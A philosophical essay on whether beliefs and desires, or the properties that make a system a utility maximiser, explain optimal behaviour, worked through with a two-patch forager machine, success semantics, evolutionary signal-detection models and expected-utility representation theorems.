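# Whether only beliefs and desires can explain optimal behaviour, or whether the properties that make a system a utility maximiser can explain it instead

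## The question, its terms and a worked example

A belief-desire explanation accounts for what someone does by citing what they believe and what they want. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) give the example of Franz, who walks to Starbucks because he wants a coffee and believes that there is coffee at Starbucks and none in his office. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes such explanations quantitative. People also apply them to animals and machines. When a rat finds its way to food or a chess program wins its games, something inside the system causes the successful behaviour. The question is whether that something has to consist of beliefs and desires.

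The belief-desire thesis is the claim that the internal states that causally explain a system's optimal behaviour are all beliefs or desires. Optimal behaviour here means behaviour with the highest expected payoff available in an environment, by some stated measure of payoff. The rival view is that other properties could explain it, above all the properties that make the system a utility maximiser ("maximiser properties"). A utility maximiser is, roughly, a system whose choices bring in as much as possible, on average, of whatever the measure counts.

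The thesis resembles a view in the philosophy of action. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends a model of human action with "no third distinct essential element in motivation" besides belief and desire. On his model, intentions, moods and decisions either reduce to beliefs and desires or belong to some other level of explanation. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* states more briefly that only a desire for some result, combined with a belief that an act will secure it, can motivate a person to act. Both statements are about people, whereas the belief-desire thesis covers anything that behaves optimally, including machines, but excludes behaviour that falls short of optimal.

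### Telling beliefs from desires

Philosophers usually separate belief from desire by direction of fit. A belief should match the world, and if it doesn't, the belief is at fault. A desire succeeds when the world comes to match it, and a mismatch gives the person a reason to change the world. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell the standard illustration, which Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record could contain exactly the same words, but if the purchases differ from the list, the man has shopped wrongly, whereas if they differ from the record, the record is wrong.

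Smith (1988) argues in *Reason and Desire* that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world should fit, so no belief could amount to having a goal. If that is right, behaviour aimed at a goal always requires a desire or a similar state.

Talk of fault and of what "should" match is normative, and hard to replace with a plain description of what beliefs and desires do. Smith tried in 1994, proposing that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that p is false, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and to dispose the person to make p true. Sobel and Copp answer with counterexamples. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road and still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting it once they start to lose. Smith's account could handle the driver's case by requiring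 that the person accept the perception as accurate, but accepting it as accurate involves believing something, so the definition of belief would be circular.

These objections make it harder to define belief and desire from scratch, but they matter much less if direction of fit is used only to sort clear cases, which is enough to state the question. The hard cases will be states that are supposed to match the world and also drive action.

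### Expected utility

Beliefs and desires vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how strongly the agent wants an outcome. Wolfgang Schwarz's course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* combines them in the standard way. Suppose an act A leads to outcome O₁ if the world is in state S₁, to O₂ if it is in S₂, and so on up to n. The expected utility of A is then

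EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) · U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

where Cr is the agent's credence and U the agent's utility. Rational agents, on this model, choose an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. Schwarz's example is a mushroom that you take, with credence 0.8, to be an edible paddy straw and, with credence 0.2, to be a deadly death cap. Give a good meal a utility of 1, death −100 and hunger −1. Eating then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, against −1 for going hungry. You should leave the mushroom alone, even though eating it would most likely end in a good meal.

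The credences in the formula are the agent's own and may be wrong. An agent with badly mistaken credences can maximise its expected utility and still starve. Optimal behaviour depends on the actual chances and on a measure of payoff that an observer may have chosen. Maximising expected utility and behaving optimally are sure to coincide when the agent's credences match the actual chances and its utilities match that measure of payoff.

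### The forager

In this example, the forager is a small machine that repeatedly chooses between two food patches, one on the left and one on the right. It sees a red or a blue cue before each choice. After red, the food is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. After blue, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Food on the left is worth 5, food on the right is worth 10, and an empty patch is worth nothing.

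| Cue | Go left | Go right | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | left |
| Blue | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | right |

The optimal policy, or mapping from situations to acts, is therefore to go left on red and right on blue. If the two cues come up equally often, it earns an average of 5.5 per trial. Always going right earns 4.5, always going left earns 2.75, and reversing the optimal policy earns 1.75.

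Here are three machines that follow the optimal policy without fail.

- The planner stores the probabilities in one place and the worths of the two foods in another. When it sees a cue it multiplies them, compares the results and goes to the better patch.
- The value table stores four numbers: 4 and 2 for left and right after red, 1.5 and 7 for left and right after blue. It looks up the two numbers for the current cue and goes with the larger. Each is an action value, a single stored number for how well an act pays in a situation, with no separate record of probability and worth.
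- The rule-follower stores "red, left; blue, right" and nothing else.

These machines respond identically to every sequence of red and blue cues, but a change in the food might distinguish them. If the food on the right became worth 25, going right after red would be worth 0.2 × 25 = 5, more than the 4 for going left. The planner would switch to the right as soon as the new worth was entered in its record. The value table has no entry for the worth of a food, so the machine that uses it would keep going left after red until the old 2 for going right was replaced with a number above 4. The rule-follower would keep going left until it was given a new rule.

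The planner has the best claim to having beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts a state as a belief if it represents how the world is, and as a desire if it represents a situation to aim for or ranks several such situations. The planner's 0.8 fits the first definition because it should match how often food turns up on the left after red, and its 5 and 10 fit the second because they rank the outcomes. One could still quibble that the 10 only records a fact about the food, which would make it another belief. It looks like a desire because of how the planner uses it.

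The value table is harder to classify as a belief or a desire. If food stopped appearing on the left, its 4 would be too high, much as a belief can be false, but the 4 also sends the machine left. Nobody could recover a credence and a utility from the 4 alone, since it equals both 0.8 × 5 and 0.4 × 10. Petersson finds the same problem with an automatic pilot. Its programmed map and its programmed destination both just make the rudder react to satellite signals, so the picture no longer separates a model with beliefs and desires from one in which a single type of state plays both roles. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about a dog that learns not to bark because barking brings pain. The learning may only weaken the connections that lead to barking, and it is unclear whether a weakened connection is a belief or a value.

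The fact that the 4 can be too high doesn't settle the matter either. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's internal states track the text it was trained on and not the world directly, and concludes that they are not beliefs, even if they represent things. Someone could object in the same way to calling a number a belief if it tracks only past payoffs.

Jonathan Bennett's discussion of a thermostat in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives a reason to deny that the rule-follower has beliefs and desires. One can describe the thermostat as doing what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, or just report that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. Bennett thinks that when a single physical account covers everything the goal-based account covers, we should prefer the physical one. The rule-follower seems to be in the same position as the thermostat. But it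 may meet Robert Stalnaker's less demanding definitions, which treat beliefs and desires as dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes them. An agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. It believes something if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if that belief and its others were true. The rule-follower acts just as something would if it wanted food and expected it on the left after red. So whether it has beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are, and philosophers disagree about that.

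### What "only" rules out

How much the belief-desire thesis claims depends on how one takes the idea that *only* beliefs and desires explain optimal behaviour.

On the exclusion reading, no states other than beliefs and desires are involved. This is Petersson's position on human action, and one clear counterexample would refute it. The value table could be one, if its numbers are neither beliefs nor desires. Even the planner is open to doubt, because the step that multiplies and compares is neither a stored probability nor a stored worth. A defender can reply that this step is a process acting on states, not a state itself.

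On the weaker, indispensability reading, other states may take part in an explanation, but no adequate explanation leaves out beliefs and desires. Petersson quotes a similar claim from Smith, that common-sense explanations all "presuppose the availability of" a belief-desire explanation. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some explanation without beliefs and desires is adequate. The value table may provide one. Its four numbers, with the instruction to pick the larger, predict everything the machine does, including its failure to switch when the food on the right becomes worth 25. An observer who attributed to it a credence of 0.2 and a desire for the richer food would expect it to switch. The defender's obvious answer is that the machine has not noticed the change. That may be fair, but it is less convincing because the machine has nowhere to record what it notices.

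Finally, on a definitional reading, whatever causes the behaviour thereby counts as a belief or a desire. Schwarz comes close to this for desire, treating utility as "an umbrella term for a diverse set of psychological states or events", from bodily cravings to moral commitments. If psychologists found 23 separate motivating factors, Schwarz would let one utility function stand for them all. This is a sensible modelling policy, and it answers the complaint that people often get up in the morning without wanting to, since a sense of duty also goes into the utility function. But as an answer to the question about causes, it makes the thesis true by definition. The rule "red, left" would count as a belief or a desire simply because it produces the behaviour, and no machine that anyone could build would be a counterexample. The exclusion and indispensability readings are therefore the ones worth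 arguing about.

### What makes a system a maximiser

The term "maximiser property" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a pattern in a system's choices, a disposition to choose in a certain way, or the internal mechanism that produces the choices.

Economists have often defined utility maximisers by patterns in their behaviour. Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, starts from what people choose and, in its strict form, treats a preference as nothing more than those choices. Philosophers have attacked the theory for decades, but Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds that it is still considerably influential among economists. Dietrich and List contrast two views of utilities and credences. On one, they merely redescribe behaviour; on the other, they stand for something as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. If being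 a maximiser is only a matter of showing the right pattern of behaviour, all three foragers are maximisers to the same degree. But the pattern seems to be the thing that needs explaining, and saying that the forager goes left on red because its choices include going left on red does little to explain it.

A disposition goes further than a pattern, because it covers what the system would do in cases that never come up. Guala argues in *Preferences* that economists' preferences are dispositions, and that one disposition can have several causes. His example is Tony, who once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since turned it down three times: once from a gut feeling, once after thinking it over, and once from habit. Guala counts all three refusals as the same preference. The three foragers also share a disposition, but only while the foods keep their present worth. Within that limit,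 all three would take the better patch after any cue. If the foods' worths change and someone enters each new value in the planner's record, only the planner is still disposed to take the better patch. It is also disputed whether a disposition causes anything or only summarises whatever does.

The rival view looks strongest on this reading, because mechanisms do cause behaviour, but the two views can also turn out to agree. The planner's mechanism for maximising combines stored probabilities with stored worths. Anyone who calls the probabilities beliefs and the worths desires will say that the maximiser property and the beliefs and desires are largely the same thing under two descriptions. The views disagree about the value table and the rule-follower, which reach the optimal policy through mechanisms with no obvious beliefs or desires.

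## Belief and desire: the argument from successful action

The main argument for the belief-desire thesis starts from the success that needs explaining. It has four premises:

1. The system succeeds in many different conditions.
2. Success across such a range is no accident, so something inside the system produces it.
3. To produce it, the system needs a state that tracks the conditions and a state that sets the goal.
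4. The state that tracks the conditions is a belief, and the state that sets the goal is a desire.

The four premises imply that beliefs and desires help to cause the success, but they leave open whether other things do too. So even if all four are true, the argument supports only the indispensability reading of the thesis.

In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau (1993) gives a version of the argument about people. If humans had no short-term desires, they would not go on eating chocolate once they knew that it made them fat and did nothing for their reproductive success. If they had no beliefs, they could not work out that they could get some at the new confectionery shop round the corner. Papineau holds that simple organisms such as insects follow fixed routines and barely adjust to new information. Since people clearly do adjust, he concludes that people's beliefs and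 desires cause their behaviour.

### How well the premises hold up

The argument applies only to systems that face varied conditions, whereas the belief-desire thesis covers all optimal behaviour. If the cue in the forager's environment is always blue, a machine that can only turn right behaves optimally there. Such a machine tracks nothing, so the argument gives no reason to credit it with beliefs.

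The premise about accidents is plausible but does little to support the argument. The rule-follower's success is no accident either, because its builder chose the rules "red, left; blue, right" knowing that they work. Design, learning and natural selection can all make success non-accidental, and each may do so through any mechanism that works. Papineau reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes roughly this view of evolution: we can be sure that our brains have some design that fits our behaviour to our needs, but the details remain open.

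The argument therefore depends on the claim that success needs two kinds of state. Papineau's reason for this claim is that the two do different jobs. An animal's desires vary because different results suit it at different times, and its beliefs vary because different means lead to a given result at different times. Keeping the two separate also saves a lot of storage. Suppose a forager may meet any of 100 cues, and the foods may have any of 100 combinations of worths. A rule-follower needs 10,000 rules to do well in every case, while a planner needs 100 entries for the probabilities, 100 for the worths and one procedure for combining them. This is a strong reason to expect separate states in a system with limited memory and a complicated life. But it is a point about economy, and a system with two cues and fixed foods would save almost no storage by keeping the states separate.

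Papineau himself describes how an animal could act without beliefs about means. If pressing a bar has usually brought food, reinforcement can give the animal a derived desire to press the bar for its own sake, with no belief that pressing brings food. The value table works similarly. Papineau regards this as a primitive method that humans have partly outgrown. For example, after many trips to the corner shop for chocolate, he still has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake.

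The last premise, that the state tracking the conditions must be a belief, is also questionable. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) describes a science museum demonstration in which visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and try to throw a basketball into a basket. They miss at first and then learn to compensate. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Nanay argues that during the relearning their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same, yet something that represents its location and guides the arm must be changing. He calls this a pragmatic representation and denies that it is a belief, because a belief could not be so insensitive to the beliefs it is supposed to rest on.

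Nanay finds a similar split in a visual illusion. A poker chip surrounded by small chips looks larger than an identical chip surrounded by large ones, but the illusion hardly affects people's grip when they reach for it, although other researchers have questioned the conditions of that experiment. A defender of the thesis could call the state that guides the hand an unconscious belief that conscious beliefs don't influence. But this broadens the meaning of "belief", and if the meaning becomes broad enough, the thesis is true by definition. Nanay's cases are therefore a problem for the exclusion reading. They are less of a problem for the indispensability reading, since the person throwing the ball also wants to score and believes that there is a basket.

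A simpler doubt is whether the rule-follower's sensor state represents anything. It changes with the cue and steers the machine, so in a minimal sense it tracks conditions, but it may be only a link in a causal chain. According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, a popular way to distinguish representations from such links is to require that a representation be decoupled from specific stimuli. The sensor state fails that test, since red switches it on and a left turn follows.

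### Success semantics

Success semantics is a theory that defines what a belief is about by the successful action the belief would produce. If it works, it therefore supports the step from tracking to belief.

Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful exactly when p is true might be called a belief that p. Nanay points out that Ramsey meant this for simple beliefs and excluded those that people express in words.

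J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. On his account, a belief and a desire together cause an act, and the belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the act will fulfil the desire. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of a man who wants exactly one desk in his room and turns down a friend's offer of a desk. The state that led him to refuse is the belief that there is already a desk in the room, because that is the condition under which refusing gets him what he wants.

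*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out that success semantics explains the truth of a belief by the success of actions, whereas we ordinarily explain people's success by the truth of their beliefs. If the content of a belief just is the condition for success, then "she succeeded because her belief was true" looks close to "she succeeded because the condition for success held". Whyte's defenders can reasonably reply that a belief gets its content from all the acts it could help to cause, so its truth can still explain why one particular act succeeded. Papineau adds that the belief and the desire explain only what the agent does. To explain why she gets what she wants, we must also say that the belief is true.

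Whyte's guarantee is hard to secure because an action based on a true belief can still fail if another belief behind it is false. Suppose you correctly believe that you own a laptop but wrongly believe that it is at home. If you go home to use it, you will fail. Whyte's solution is to start with whole sets of beliefs. The content of a single belief is what the success conditions of all the sets containing it have in common, much as one solves simultaneous equations for one unknown.

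The philosopher Robert Brandom raised a harder case, in which all your beliefs are true but the laptop has broken without your knowing. Whyte replied that people always act on a further belief that nothing will get in the way, so the person with the broken laptop does have a false belief. Nanay thinks this reply fails however one defines the extra belief. If it is meant to be a belief people need in order to act, the reply is wrong, because people often try things they are unsure will work. If it is defined as whatever further belief would guarantee success when true, then the claim that true beliefs guarantee success is empty. Nanay makes a weaker claim, that a correct pragmatic representation makes the act it guides more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. This is more plausible than Whyte's version, but it no longer covers beliefs. González de Prado Salas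 (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, considers the problems of success semantics unsolved.

Degrees of belief are a particular problem for the simple formula when the question is about expected utility. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* gives the example of Ida, who likes money and whose credence in p is 0.5. She accepts a bet that pays $500 if p is false and otherwise costs nothing. Her act succeeds if p is false, so the simple formula gives her belief the wrong content. The usual reply, which Papineau also makes, is to look at what the state would do if it were a full belief. This works tolerably for the planner. If its number for food on the left after red were 1 instead of 0.8, and its number for the right were 0, it would go left, and going left would succeed exactly when the food was there. But the reply identifies only what the 0.8 is about, not what makes the number a credence of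 0.8.

### The circularity objection

Whyte's formula explains the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires. The natural way to define the content of a desire is as whatever the acts it motivates would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true, so each definition depends on the other.

Mutual dependence need not defeat the two definitions, because one can define two things together by their roles in a single theory, as one might define a lock and a key. But these definitions leave too much open. Papineau compares them to a single equation with two unknowns. Both express the principle that acts based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them, and too many assignments of content to beliefs and desires fit that principle.

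In the forager example, suppose one person says that the planner wants food and, after red, believes it will find food on the left. Another says that it wants an empty patch and believes the left patch is empty. Both attributions fit the principle, since in each case going left would get the planner what it wants if its belief were true. Most people would find the second attribution perverse, but success semantics needs a reason to reject it that doesn't already assume what the planner wants.

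Whyte replied in 1991 by identifying some desires whose content does not depend on beliefs. Each of these basic desires is for whatever result makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that produced the result. If eating chocolate ends a craving and makes the person more likely to do the same thing the next time the craving comes, the craving was for chocolate. From the content of the basic desires, one can work out the content of the beliefs that combine with them, and then that of all the other desires.

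Papineau gives counterexamples to both parts of the test. Eating salted peanuts can strengthen the desire for them, and people sometimes stop wanting grapes they can't reach. His corner shop example shows that satisfying a desire doesn't always reinforce the behaviour that satisfied it. Shojaeenejad adds that a good enough imitation chocolate would end the craving and reinforce the behaviour just as well as real chocolate, even though the person wanted real chocolate. Shojaeenejad proposes starting from desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, which imitation chocolate does provide.

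Chandler objects to the next stage of Whyte's plan. A belief can combine with all sorts of desires, so Whyte's formula needs the fulfilment conditions of all of them. The basic desires supply only some, and Whyte planned to derive the rest later, from the beliefs. Shojaeenejad tries to avoid this problem by building up in levels, from simple desires to the beliefs that serve them and then to more complex desires. That looks like the best available repair, but it makes desire depend on a capacity to learn. The planner, which was supposed to be the clearest case of a machine with beliefs and desires, never changes its habits, so nothing reinforces them, and by Whyte's test it has no basic desires.

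### Biological purpose

Papineau supplies the missing equation from biology. He defines a thing's purpose as the effect for which some past process selected it. A desire is for the result it was selected to produce. A belief is true in the conditions where the acts it prompts will satisfy desires, because beliefs were selected to guide acts in that way. This selection can happen over generations or as a single animal learns.

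This rules out the perverse reading, on which the foraging machine wants empty patches, if the machine has the right kind of history. If earlier versions survived because they found food, then the state that drives its search has the purpose of getting food.

Papineau's theory has the drawback of making content depend on the past. Swampman, an imaginary creature that philosophers discuss, comes into existence by chance and is physically just like an ordinary person. No process selected his states for anything, so on Papineau's theory they have no purposes and hence no content. On Whyte's theory, content depends only on what a state tends to cause, so Swampman has the same kinds of beliefs as anyone else. Shojaeenejad counts this as an advantage of Whyte's theory.

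Two planners could have identical parts even if one was produced by selection and the other by a freak accident. They would make the same choices, and the same internal events would cause those choices. If only the first has beliefs and desires, then whatever makes its states beliefs and desires plays no part in causing its choices. Papineau could answer that the states cause the choices, and that their history only settles what to call them. But then the second planner's states cause optimal behaviour without being beliefs or desires, which the belief-desire thesis denies is possible. He could still say that chance never in fact produces such planners.

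### An agent that cares only about payoff

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use decision theory to argue for belief, without settling what gives beliefs their content. Their opponents hold that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict which words come next. The paper compares the model to an investor who cares only about her returns. Although she is only maximising profit, she still has beliefs about how firms will perform, and these help her decide what to buy.

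More generally, better information can improve an expected utility maximiser's choices, even though the agent doesn't value truth for its own sake. When the forager's two cues are equally common, the optimal policy earns 1 more per trial than always going right, which is the best the machine can do without the cues. The cues are therefore worth 1 per trial to it. If using a cue doesn't itself reduce utility, having it can't make the best available policy worse, since the machine could always ignore it.

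That shows we cannot infer "it has no beliefs" from "it only maximises". It also suggests that beliefs and maximising often explain behaviour together, since the investor's beliefs are part of how she maximises. It does not establish that every maximiser has beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that it does. They call the idea that language models have beliefs "a very live hypothesis" and the question "largely an empirical matter". In their own experiments, two existing methods of detecting such beliefs failed to generalise. They are cautious partly because of evolutionary research on when information is worth having.

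### When tracking the environment pays

Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober, Christopher Stephens and Rory Smead have built models of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann summarise the models as showing when an agent should learn from its environment and act on what it has learned, and when it should not. When it should not, selection does not favour forming beliefs and may even work against it.

In *The signal detection model*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) distinguishes the costs of wrong decisions from the cost of the machinery that makes flexible behaviour possible. His simpler model includes only the costs of wrong decisions, and he uses it to work out whether an organism should use a cue with a given reliability. His next model includes both kinds of cost and lets organisms shape how reliable their cues are, so the problem becomes finding the best cue that the organism's physical connections to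 the world allow.

The forager can illustrate both costs. Let b be the share of trials with a blue cue and c the cost per trial of detecting and using the cue. The average payoffs are then

- using the cue: 4(1 − b) + 7b − c
- always going right: 2(1 − b) + 7b
- always going left: 4(1 − b) + 1.5b

Using the cue beats always going right if 2(1 − b) is greater than c, and beats always going left if 5.5b is greater than c. Here are the results when c is 0.5.

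| Share of blue cues | Using the cue, after its cost | Best fixed response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.75 (left) |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.5 (right) |
| 90% | 6.2 | 6.5 (right) |

With this penalty for using the cue, the machine does better using it when between about 9 and 75 per cent of trials are blue. Outside that range, one patch is the better choice so often that the machine does best by going there every time without using the cue.

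Variation in the environment is not enough either. If the food on the right is worth 25, going right is better after both red and blue. The cue is still just as informative about where the food is, but it makes no difference to the best choice, so a machine that uses any resources to detect it wastes them.

These sums measure the value of tracking the cue, not the value of having beliefs, since the rule-follower uses the cue too. While the foods keep their worth, it gains as much as the planner, presumably with machinery that needs fewer resources. The planner does better when worths change. Suppose the food on the right is worth 10 half the time and 25 the other half, the cues are equally common, and the planner always has the current figure. The planner then averages 8.375 per trial, against 8.125 for the rule-follower. Natural selection would therefore favour separate records of probability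 and worth only if keeping them used up less than the extra 0.25 per trial. In a steadier world, it would favour the rule-follower, which would behave optimally without obvious beliefs or desires.

Even where tracking the environment benefits an organism, accurate beliefs may not. The standard example is an animal that hears a rustle in the grass. Suppose there is a predator one time in ten, fleeing loses the animal 1 unit of fitness, and staying when there is a predator loses it 50. Staying loses 5 units on average, so the animal should flee every time, although nine times in ten there is no predator. If it flees because it believes that a predator is there, selection has favoured a belief that is usually false. This is the "better safe than sorry" argument, and several authors accept its general point. Feldman argues that natural selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs,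 and *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs* (2020) describes how organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those that take none.

An animal with an accurate credence of 0.1 would also flee if it wanted strongly enough to avoid being eaten, so the example is weakened by the fact that the animal doesn't need a false belief. An all-or-nothing belief may be easier to store than a credence, however, which would restore some of the argument's force. In later work Nanay takes a middle position, arguing that selection favours correctness only in the representations directly involved in bringing about and guiding action.

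Other cases seem to involve useful errors. McKay and Dennett argue in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that some positive illusions are adaptive in themselves, not just by-products of a system that usually gets things right. Papineau discusses a soldier whom evolution has disposed to believe, against the evidence, that he won't be hurt. The belief keeps him from running away and losing the spoils of battle. Papineau replies that getting him to fight is a special purpose of this belief, and that the normal purpose of beliefs, satisfying desires, still requires truth. A coward who wants above all to stay unhurt will not satisfy that desire by fighting in the false belief that he is safe. Smead, whom Levinstein and Herrmann also cite, studied interactions in which an agent gains by misperceiving the payoffs. For instance, an animal that overrates a disputed patch might fight so hard for it that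 rivals stay away. All these cases involve false beliefs, and an explanation that cites a false belief is still a belief-desire explanation, so they undermine the idea that success requires truth more than the idea that it requires belief.

### Belief-like and goal-like properties from physics

An argument from 2020 starts with simple physical assumptions and no psychology. It concerns an imaginary scientist who has no concept of a mind and can think about other things only as physical objects. She studies a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and, within five seconds, drops out of one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. In more than 90 per cent of trials, the blob ends up under the chute the ball falls from. She knows the blob's top speed but nothing about how it works.

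She wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. Without knowing the mechanism, she can't reason forward from its starting state, but she can reason backward from where it will probably end up. If the ball will fall on the left, the blob should be under the left chute by the fifth second. At its top speed, it can get there in time only if it is on the left side by the third. She is now explaining behaviour by its outcome, which is much like explaining it by a goal. She hasn't yet attributed anything like a belief to the blob, and for all she knows the ball attracts it like a magnet.

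She then changes the experiment so that a lead-lined box closes around the slope after the ball's release. Once it has closed, she turns on a magnetic field that diverts the ball from the left chute to the right. If she reasons backward from where the ball will actually fall, she will expect the blob to go right. But no influence from the diversion can reach the blob through the closed box, so the blob should go left, as it would have without the field. To predict this, she has to imagine that the ball falls on the left and ask what the blob would do to end up under it. The imagined situation serves as a false belief and being under the ball as a goal.

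The argument gives sufficient conditions for this style of explanation to be the practical one, but leaves open whether the blob has beliefs. The scientist needs it because she can't see inside the blob and the starting speeds and angles that send the ball left form a long list with no visible pattern. If she opened the blob and found that list inside, with "left" or "right" against each entry, she could predict both experiments without mentioning goals or unreal situations, and the blob would be a rule-follower with very many rules.

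## Choices that fit a utility function

The scientist studying the blob could observe only its behaviour. Decision theorists have worked out when an observer with only this evidence can describe a system's choices as maximising expected utility, and how much can be learned from that description. Making choices that fit the description is the weakest maximiser property, since it concerns only the pattern in the choices.

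### What representation theorems prove

A representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some set of numbers reproduces those preferences by a stated rule. The two best-known theorems about expected utility are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, published in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage's, published in 1954.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They set four conditions:

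- For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that the rest of the gamble is the same.

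An agent meets these conditions if and only if it ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale. The theorem implies nothing about the agent's credences, because the probabilities are given as part of the lotteries.

Savage wanted to derive credences as well. He considered acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, and he gave no probabilities for the states. His main conditions are these:

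- Preferences among acts are complete and transitive, as in the first two conditions above.
- States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act is better.
- If one outcome is better than another, it is still better when the agent gets it only in certain states, unless the agent treats those states as impossible.
- Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
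- The agent is not indifferent among all outcomes.
- The agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in one small part never reverses a strict preference.

A further condition covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If an agent meets all the conditions, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents its preferences as maximising expected utility. The utility function is again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

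The claim of "exactly one" depends on three assumptions about the form of the representation. The numbers for belief must obey the laws of probability, they must combine with utilities by the expected utility formula, and an outcome must have the same utility in every state. Without these assumptions, other numbers fit the same preferences equally well.

### A second set of numbers for the forager

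Savage's theorem requires the agent's preferences among all possible acts, but the forager makes only two choices. It goes left after red and right after blue. If the food is worth 5 on the left and 10 on the right, going left is better whenever the probability of food on the left is above two thirds. The forager's choices therefore fit any credence above two thirds after red and any credence below two thirds after blue.

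A larger set of choices would narrow this down only partly. Suppose an observer decides that both foods are worth 10 to the machine, and that its credence that there is food on the left is about 0.67 after red and 0.18 after blue.

| Cue and act | Original numbers | Equal-worth numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Red, go left | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 |
| Red, go right | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.33 × 10 = 3.3 |
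| Blue, go left | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 |
| Blue, go right | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.82 × 10 = 8.2 |

On both accounts, going left after red is worth twice as much as going right, and the proportions after blue also match. So the accounts also agree about more complicated choices. For example, if a gate shuts off the left patch at random half the time, both imply that the machine will be indifferent between left and right after red. Choices that the machine makes before it sees a cue don't distinguish the accounts either, if the observer also takes the machine's credence in a red cue to be about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

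The observer can't tell the accounts apart because each food turns up on only one side. A better test would use the same prize for food on either side, say one unit of battery charge. After red, the observer could let the machine choose between winning the prize if the food is on the left and winning it if the machine draws a winning ticket from a drum in which 75 of the 100 tickets win. A machine with a credence of 0.8 that the food is on the left should bet on the food, and one with a credence of 0.67 should choose the drum. After blue, a drum with 25 winning tickets would separate a credence of 0.3 from one of 0.18. The drum is needed because both accounts favour the left after red and the right after blue, so a bet between the two sides wouldn't distinguish them.

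This test works only if charge is worth the same to the machine wherever the food is. Suppose instead that a unit of charge is worth 2 when the food is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. With the equal-worth account's credence of 0.67 that the food is on the left, the bet on the food has an expected utility of 0.67 × 2 = 1.33, and the bet on the drum has 0.75 × (0.67 × 2 + 0.33 × 1) = 1.25. The machine therefore bets on the food, just as it would if its credence were 0.8 and charge were always worth the same. So the equal-worth account still fits the machine's choice if everything is worth twice as much to the machine when the food is on the left.

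The general method in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* is to replace the probability p that fits the agent's preferences with any other probability c that is above zero wherever p is, then multiply the utility of each outcome in each state by p/c. Since c × (p/c) = p, every act keeps the same expected utility. The new credences can even rank the states in a different order of likelihood.

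Savage's theorem yields 0.8 rather than 0.67 because it allows only utilities that stay the same across states, but his conditions on preference don't establish that the agent's utilities are like that. The conditions rule out preferring an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun, at least if those are the outcomes. They still allow charge to be worth twice as much in one state as in another, because more charge is better than less wherever the food is. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that people arguably also have utilities that vary with the state, and that the standard theorems cannot represent such people correctly.

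It would be odd for battery charge to become twice as valuable because of where some food is. But we find this odd because we know what batteries do and can guess how someone would build such a machine, not because of any choice the machine made.

### Beliefs that are not probabilities

The assumption that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability is also optional. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) showed that preferences that fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break those laws, if one changes the rule for combining degrees of belief with utilities.

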